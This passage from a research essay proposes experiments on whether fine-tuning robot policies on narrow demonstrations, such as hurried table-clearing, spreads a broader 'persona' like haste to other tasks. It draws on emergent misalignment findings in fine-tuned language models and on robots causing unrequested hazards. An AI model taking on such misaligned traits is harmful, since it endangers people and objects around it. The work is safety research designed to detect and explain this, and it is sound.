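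The researchers measure how much the action network relies on the predicted future with a "temporal ratio", which is its attention to future frames divided by its attention to the current one. Successful runs had higher ratios, and designs with higher ratios tended to do better on recombined tasks. Most of the improvement in the table came from choosing a better design, which reached 55.7%. The remaining 3.7 points came from a method that, when the ratio rises, strengthens the influence of both the instruction and a longer predicted future.

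The ratio also changed during a task, rising while the robot chose an object or a destination and falling while it grasped or placed something. If the generator predicted a gentle person, that prediction would therefore influence where the robot puts a cup more than how softly it puts it down, so the robot might inherit little of the gentleness. However, attention is only a rough guide to influence, and the study did not vary the manner of the predicted movement.

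Some designs limit the damage by protecting the generator. Mishra and colleagues got their best results on recombined tasks when they changed only a small set of added weights. Guo and colleagues used the same technique in the early stages of action training and reached 63.9% on the recombined tasks, after much more training on video. *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* (2026) reports that performance on one part of LIBERO fell when training departed from what the video model had learned to do, for instance when the noise level on the predicted frames never varied. All of these experiments measured task success. They show that a robot can lose or ignore its knowledge of what to do. A temperament learned from video would have to survive the same training, but the experiments did not test whether such a temperament existed.

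### Robots that skip the video

Generating video is slow, so several teams avoid it while the robot is working. Fast-WAM is trained to predict future frames, but when it controls the robot, it derives actions from the video generator's representation of the current image.

*iWAM* (Kapoor, Mark and colleagues, 2026) compared this design with one that generates the future and then infers the actions from it. Both policies used the same generator and action networks of the same size, and trained on the robot recordings in DROID. On three real-world tasks that were not in the training data, the policy that generated the future succeeded in 80.0% of trials and the one that didn't succeeded in 13.3%. In one task, the policy that didn't generate the future put at least one block in a bowl in 80% of trials but never all three.

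The researchers also trained the two designs on LIBERO and tested them after changing the objects, their positions or the instructions. With LIBERO, they could compare training the generator and the action network jointly with training them in two separate stages.

| | Joint training | Two stages |
|---|---|---|
| Generates the future | 51.6% | 54.4% |
| Skips the future | 44.5% | 51.3% |

Training in separate stages helped both designs, which suggests that joint training did some damage. It helped the faster design more. On the practised tasks, all four versions succeeded in 97% to 99% of attempts, so the usual LIBERO test would not have shown the difference.

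The reason for the gap affects whether a policy could reproduce different temperaments. Several futures can follow from the same image, and the noise sample that a generator turns into a clip determines which one it shows. A policy that sees only the current image has to act without any one future having been selected. Kapoor and colleagues propose a compromise in which the policy receives the noise that corresponds to one future and runs the generator once, without producing the clip. They report success close to that of full generation in simulation, with about a sixth of the delay. If the generator represents hasty and careful futures, this design could keep them separate, at least within one stretch of action.

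Other designs probably blur hasty and careful futures together. Jo, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Future Representation Distillation for Imagination-free World Action Models*, trained a network to predict, from the current image and the instruction, how a frozen generator would represent the whole clip. Because the network makes one prediction for each image, it should tend towards a compromise between the futures that could follow. The resulting policy, DreamFree, still reached 71.7% task success on RoboCasa, compared with 44.7% for a version of Fast-WAM with a generator of the same size. On a real robot, it ran 17.8 times as fast as DreamZero.

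*W2A* (Zhang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) removes the generator after training. It compresses the generator's internal activity to the few directions that vary most and trains a new action network to match them while the network learns from demonstrations. The network succeeded in 95.9% of attempts on LIBERO and was about 21 times as fast as a typical world-action model. The compression is meant to discard visual detail that doesn't help with action, but it could also discard a difference in temperament, because the generator's activity would differ much less between two people doing the same task with slightly different care than between two different tasks.

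Such a robot can still learn by watching. Jo and colleagues showed that DreamFree could learn new tasks from video demonstrations without any record of the actions, even when the videos showed a different kind of body. They did not compare demonstrators who did the same task in different ways, so it remains unknown whether a robot that learned to fold a towel from a hurried person would also fold it hurriedly.

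## How to test for persona selection outside language

A direct test would be to fine-tune a robot, video or game-playing model on a few demonstrations of one task, then measure traits in its actions that the demonstrations did not show. Nobody appears to have published such a test as of October 2026. Eleven searches of preprints from 2025 onwards and two wider web searches, using terms for robots, video, games and chess, found none. The searches did not cover toy models trained on artificial agents, so a small experiment on those models may exist.

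Gulati and Raval's study sounds the closest to a test of persona selection outside language, because they call their fine-tuned model a vision-language agent, but they scored only the text it wrote. In robot policies, narrow changes have affected unrelated tasks without anything like a trait being involved. Liu and colleagues trained a robot only to hold still on one task, and it stopped completing its other tasks too, presumably because the trained behaviour itself had spread to them.

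*Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to delete single skills from a robot policy that had ten. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of the network on one skill, computed how its weights had changed, and subtracted that change from the full policy. For five skills this worked fairly selectively. In 20 new trials of each, the policy never completed the deleted skill, but it kept only 52% of its earlier success on the other nine on average, and 4% in the worst case. In an earlier round of tests, a random change of the same size cut success on the target skill by only 25%, so general damage doesn't explain the deletion. The researchers measured only success, so the results show that deleting one skill weakened many others, but can't show whether the robot's manner changed.

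*MotionTrans* (2025) trains policies on recordings of people in virtual reality along with robot recordings, and reports an effect closer to a manner of acting. When the robot recordings covered a single task, the policy seemed to pick up a bias towards the height at which that task places objects. Such a habit can spread without the policy representing the person who had it.

### A design with harmless traits

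Haste is a suitable trait because researchers can study it without building a malicious robot. The test is easiest to run in simulation, where an experimenter can control who did what in the pretraining data and run thousands of rollouts.

Suppose 200 demonstrators each do ten chores in one session, and 20 of them hurry throughout. These 20 move fast, pass close to obstacles, grip hard and don't wait when someone reaches across. The experimenter trains a policy to imitate whole sessions, with enough history in its input to infer what kind of demonstrator it is copying. The input also includes a label for each demonstrator, which supplies the fixed role that robot data usually lack. The experimenter then fine-tunes the policy on 50 recordings of hurried table-clearing under a new label, and uses the same label in the tests.

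The 50 recordings must not show the traits under test, so the table should stand in open space with nobody near it, and the demonstrators should grip the cups with a set force. Domingues and colleagues similarly left out test items about the subject their language model was trained on.

The measurements come from other chores:

- Clearance is the smallest distance between a tray that the robot carries and a vase beside its route.
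- Grip force is the steady force on an egg after the robot has lifted it.
- Waiting is whether the arm stops when a simulated person's hand enters its path, and stays still until the hand has gone.

Some of the tools exist. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) records excessive contact force and displaced bystander objects in runs that otherwise succeed. The experimenter should still check that the three measures can detect a manner, and a policy with a built-in style input would help. In *TacStyle* (2026), a network compresses each recording into a few numbers that represent its style, and the policy takes those numbers as an input. Setting such an input to haste should shift all three measures. If it doesn't, finding no change after fine-tuning would be weak evidence that the policy's manner stayed the same.

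It is safer to start with scripted haste than with recordings of naturally impatient people. When Wang and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned language models on human-written answers, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. If a robot did not change after training on natural recordings, the signal might have been too weak.

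### What each comparison should show

Persona selection, as Marks and colleagues describe it, and a local rule about tables make different predictions for the other chores.

| Comparison | Persona selection predicts | A local rule predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Hurried or careful table-clearing data, in equal amounts | Hurried data make the robot less careful elsewhere, and careful data make it slightly more so | No change from either |
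| With or without pretraining on many demonstrators | Change only with it | No change in either |
| Original or shuffled pretraining sessions | Change only with the original sessions | No change in either |
| The fine-tuning label or another demonstrator's label at test | Change mainly under the fine-tuning label | No change under either |
| More or less text | Change without any text if motion data taught the persona, and only with enough text if text taught it | No change in any version |

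Any clear change in the other chores would count against a purely local rule, but it would not establish persona selection on its own, because haste could also spread through weights that many movements share. Most of the comparisons are meant to distinguish between these two explanations.

Fine-tuning on the careful data controls for the effects of fine-tuning itself, like the matched benign controls in language-model work. If hurried and careful data both reduced clearance, haste would not be the cause. Under persona selection, the careful group should change only a little, because 90% of the demonstrators were careful. If the two kinds of people cut close as often as the careful and reckless drivers tailgated, the robot would start by cutting close 9.5% of the time, and selecting the careful type couldn't lower that rate below 5%.

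The version without pretraining can't use table-clearing recordings alone, because the network would never have learned to carry an egg. Instead, the same network could start from random weights, learn the test chores from one careful demonstrator, and then be fine-tuned on the hurried recordings of table-clearing. If it then carried the egg hastily, the haste would have spread without a range of people to select from. The two stages have to stay separate, because mixing ordinary demonstrations into the fine-tuning might suppress the spread, as it did for Liu and colleagues.

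Shuffling is the most informative comparison. The experimenter cuts every session into its ten chores and builds new sessions from pieces by different demonstrators. The shuffled data contain the same movements in the same proportions, but hurrying at the table no longer predicts gripping an egg hard. This matches the population of drivers in which line-crossers and tailgaters were unrelated groups. If fine-tuning still made the robot careless elsewhere, shared weights would be a better explanation than persona selection. All the pieces must use the same simulated arm and background, or the network could detect the joins and treat each piece separately. Each new session also needs a single label of its own.

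To measure the effect of text, researchers could compare three versions of the policy, all trained on the same robot recordings. The first would receive each task as a number and process images with a network that never learned from captions. The second would receive short instructions through an encoder trained on captions, and the third would be built on a full language model. A change in the first version would be the best evidence that recorded behaviour alone can teach a persona.

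### Lost skill that looks like carelessness

Fine-tuning can make a robot worse at its other tasks, and a clumsy robot can cause accidents. *OGAM* (2026) gave the robot model OpenVLA 87 computer-generated instructions, and 13 of the runs produced hazards that nobody had asked for. In three of them, the robot tipped a wine bottle while failing to grasp it. Training can also cause such accidents. Liu and colleagues compared methods for suppressing a task, and one method raised the rate of drops, falls and similar incidents from 12.1% to 27.5%. In nearly all runs with that method, the robot's commands also reached the controller's limits. The simpler explanation is that training had damaged the robot's control, though an observer might call the robot reckless.

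A model can also appear cautious because it lacks skill. Chen and colleagues found that on several unsafe tasks, the model that finished less often reached the critical point more often. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of household tasks with separate safety rules. Policies with no training on the benchmark appeared safe in 78–83% of runs, but they broke a rule in 30–54% of the runs in which they touched a task object. Fine-tuning raised the share of runs in which $\pi_{0.5}$ engaged with the task from 41% to 84%, and cut the violation rate in those runs from 54% to 21%. The violation rate over all runs fell only from about 22% to 18%, which hides most of the improvement.

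An experimenter should therefore sort the hurried robot's runs by how far it got with the task. *RedVLA* (2026) divides unsafe runs into those where the robot completed its task, those where it made a real attempt and those where its behaviour collapsed. A loss of clearance mainly in collapsed runs suggests that the robot lost skill. Completed runs alone leave out cases where haste caused the failure, so the experimenter should report clearance for both completed runs and all runs.

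*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) distinguishes whether a robot should do something from whether it could, which suggests a more direct check. A tester could place the vase so that the robot can reach the shelf only through a narrow gap. If the robot gets the tray through the gap cleanly but brushes past the vase when there is plenty of room, it is able to keep its distance but doesn't. A similar check for grip would use an egg so fragile that only a light hold succeeds.

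### Speed without haste

A policy that has only learned to move faster may score worse on all three measures. If the gripper behaves like a spring, its peak force on an object is proportional to its closing speed, so closing 30% faster raises the peak force by 30%. A faster arm swings wider on corners and passes closer to the vase. It may also finish before the person's hand arrives, so it has no reason to wait.

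Part of the solution is to choose measures that speed doesn't determine. Steady grip force after lifting is a better measure than peak force on contact, and the hand should appear when the arm reaches a set point on its route rather than at a set time. The experimenter can also replay the original policy's paths at the fine-tuned policy's speed and measure the resulting clearance and force. Only a change beyond this baseline needs further explanation. Rao and colleagues had to match answer lengths in language-model data for a similar reason.

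Speed can also carry over because a policy simply continues its current motion. *What Training Robot Policies Taught Me About Emergent Capabilities and Control*, a blog post by an engineering student who proposes VLAs as test subjects for safety research, describes a household robot that learned to continue whatever motion its joint positions implied. Its training loss looked excellent, but it could hardly start a movement. To correct this, the team hid the joint positions in up to 60% of training examples. A policy with this shortcut that starts an egg chore fast would tend to stay fast, whatever it had learned about people. Every test should therefore begin from the same resting pose, and the experimenter should repeat some tests with the joint positions hidden. The conversion from network outputs to real movements must also stay the same before and after fine-tuning.

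### An effect that comes from the language part

A real change in a robot's manner might come from text even if the fine-tuning data contained only movements. *PEPA* presented the same situation ten times to each of several written personalities, and the lazy one consistently favoured rest while the playful one divided its choices between exploring and regulating itself. A robot built on a language model could acquire a hurried persona in that language model, which would be the kind of persona selection already familiar from language models.

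Comparing versions with more and less text is the main safeguard. A simpler check is to combine the original vision-language part with the fine-tuned action expert, then do the reverse. If the robot is hasty only with the fine-tuned vision-language part, text or captions may be responsible. Wang, Guo and colleagues did something close to this for one skill. Subtracting the weight change from the vision-language part alone removed the skill as completely as the full edit, while subtracting it from the action part alone left success at 80%. But the vision-language part also processes images, so a swap can show where an effect is located without showing that words produced it.

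### A direction found before fine-tuning

If fine-tuning selects something that pretraining had already taught, the experimenter should be able to find it first. Let $u$ be the direction, scaled to length 1, from the original network's average activity in careful sessions to its average in hurried ones. The sessions should leave out table-clearing and the test chores. After fine-tuning, run both networks on the same observation $x$ and compute the shift along that direction:

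$$s(x) = u^{\top}\big(h_1(x) - h_0(x)\big)$$

where $h_0$ and $h_1$ are the activity before and after fine-tuning. Persona selection predicts that $s$ is positive during the egg and tray chores, and that the fine-tuned networks with the largest shifts have also become the least careful. It should predict this better than the similarity between a chore and table-clearing does. Similarity is a serious rival, because Zhang and colleagues found in language models that the more the activity on test prompts overlapped with the activity on training prompts, the more alike the two shifts were.

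Prediction doesn't establish that the direction causes the change. To test that, the experimenter removes only the shift while the robot works, replacing $h_1(x)$ with $h_1(x) - s(x)\,u$. If $R_0$ is the rate of cutting close before fine-tuning, $R_1$ the rate afterwards and $R'$ the rate with the shift removed, the share of the change that the direction accounts for is

$$\frac{R_1 - R'}{R_1 - R_0}$$

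With rates of 9.5%, 36% and 15%, this share would be $(36-15)/(36-9.5) = 21/26.5$, or about 79%. Adding the direction to the original network should also make it hasty in chores that weren't used for fine-tuning. If fine-tuning taught only a local rule, the share should be near zero, and the other chores should show no shift to remove.

Persona directions have failed this kind of test in language models. *Social Priors* (2026) used the role and trait vectors that Lu and colleagues published for Qwen3-32B to try to reproduce or undo the effect of fine-tuning. Steering the models along the combined persona direction changed the money they sent in a trust game by at most nine cents. Fine-tuning may have acted on something other than persona, or along a direction that the published vectors missed. A direction may also lose its meaning during fine-tuning, a question that *What Models Express,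 Suppress, and Resist* (2026) leaves open. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) offers a way to check, by extracting vectors at successive points in pretraining and applying them to the post-trained model.

An edit that stops a robot from hurrying might do so by destroying its ability to move. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) changed individual features of the activity in $\pi_{0.5}$ and compared the effects with those of changing randomly chosen features. The vision-language part barely responded, but the action expert collapsed under nearly every method of choosing features except random choice. The experimenter therefore has to show that the robot still succeeds at its chores after the edit, and that edits of the same size in random directions don't stop the hurrying.

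### How many rollouts the test needs

Suppose that each run counts as either cutting close to the vase or not. To detect a rise from a rate $p_0$ to a rate $p_1$ with 80% power at the 5% level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

rollouts, where $\bar p$ is the average of the two rates. Power of 80% means that the experiment would detect a real rise of this size four times in five. If haste spread as fully as recklessness did in the driving example, the rate would rise from 9.5% to 36%, and each group would need about 40 rollouts. A rise from 9.5% to 15% would take about 560.

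Some robot studies use 10 rollouts per condition. An exact test comparing two groups of 10 would detect even the rise to 36% only about 11% of the time. Wang, Guo and colleagues ran 20 trials, which is enough to show that a skill has gone, but zero successes in 20 are still compatible with a true rate of up to 16%. Domingues and colleagues dropped any behaviour with fewer than 100 test items because its rate would be too noisy.

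The effects may be small. In *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), ten times as many demonstrations lowered one measure of unsafe behaviour in $\pi_{0.5}$ from 12.7% to 10%, and confirming a difference of that size would take about 2,200 rollouts per group. Recording clearance in centimetres can reduce the number of rollouts needed. If clearances follow a bell curve that shifts as a whole, the rise from 9.5% to 15% corresponds to a shift of 0.27 standard deviations, which about 210 rollouts per group can detect.

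Comparing changes requires more rollouts. To show that a rise from 9.5% to 36% occurs with the original sessions but not with the shuffled ones, the experimenter has to measure both networks before and after fine-tuning. That takes about 55 rollouts in each of the four groups, or about 1,000 in each if the rise is only to 15%.

These figures treat every rollout as independent, but rollouts from one fine-tuned network share whatever accidents occurred in its training. Liu and colleagues, for instance, used a single training seed. Suppose that a tenth of the variation in outcomes lies between networks that received the same data with different seeds. With $K$ networks and $m$ rollouts from each, the evidence is worth

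$$\frac{Km}{1 + 0.1\,(m-1)}$$

independent rollouts. To match 40 of them, an experimenter needs 36 rollouts from each of five networks, 180 in all, but only six from each of ten networks. For the smaller rise, five networks would never be enough, because their evidence can't be worth more than 50 independent rollouts however long they run. The experimenter would have to fine-tune at least 57 networks per group.
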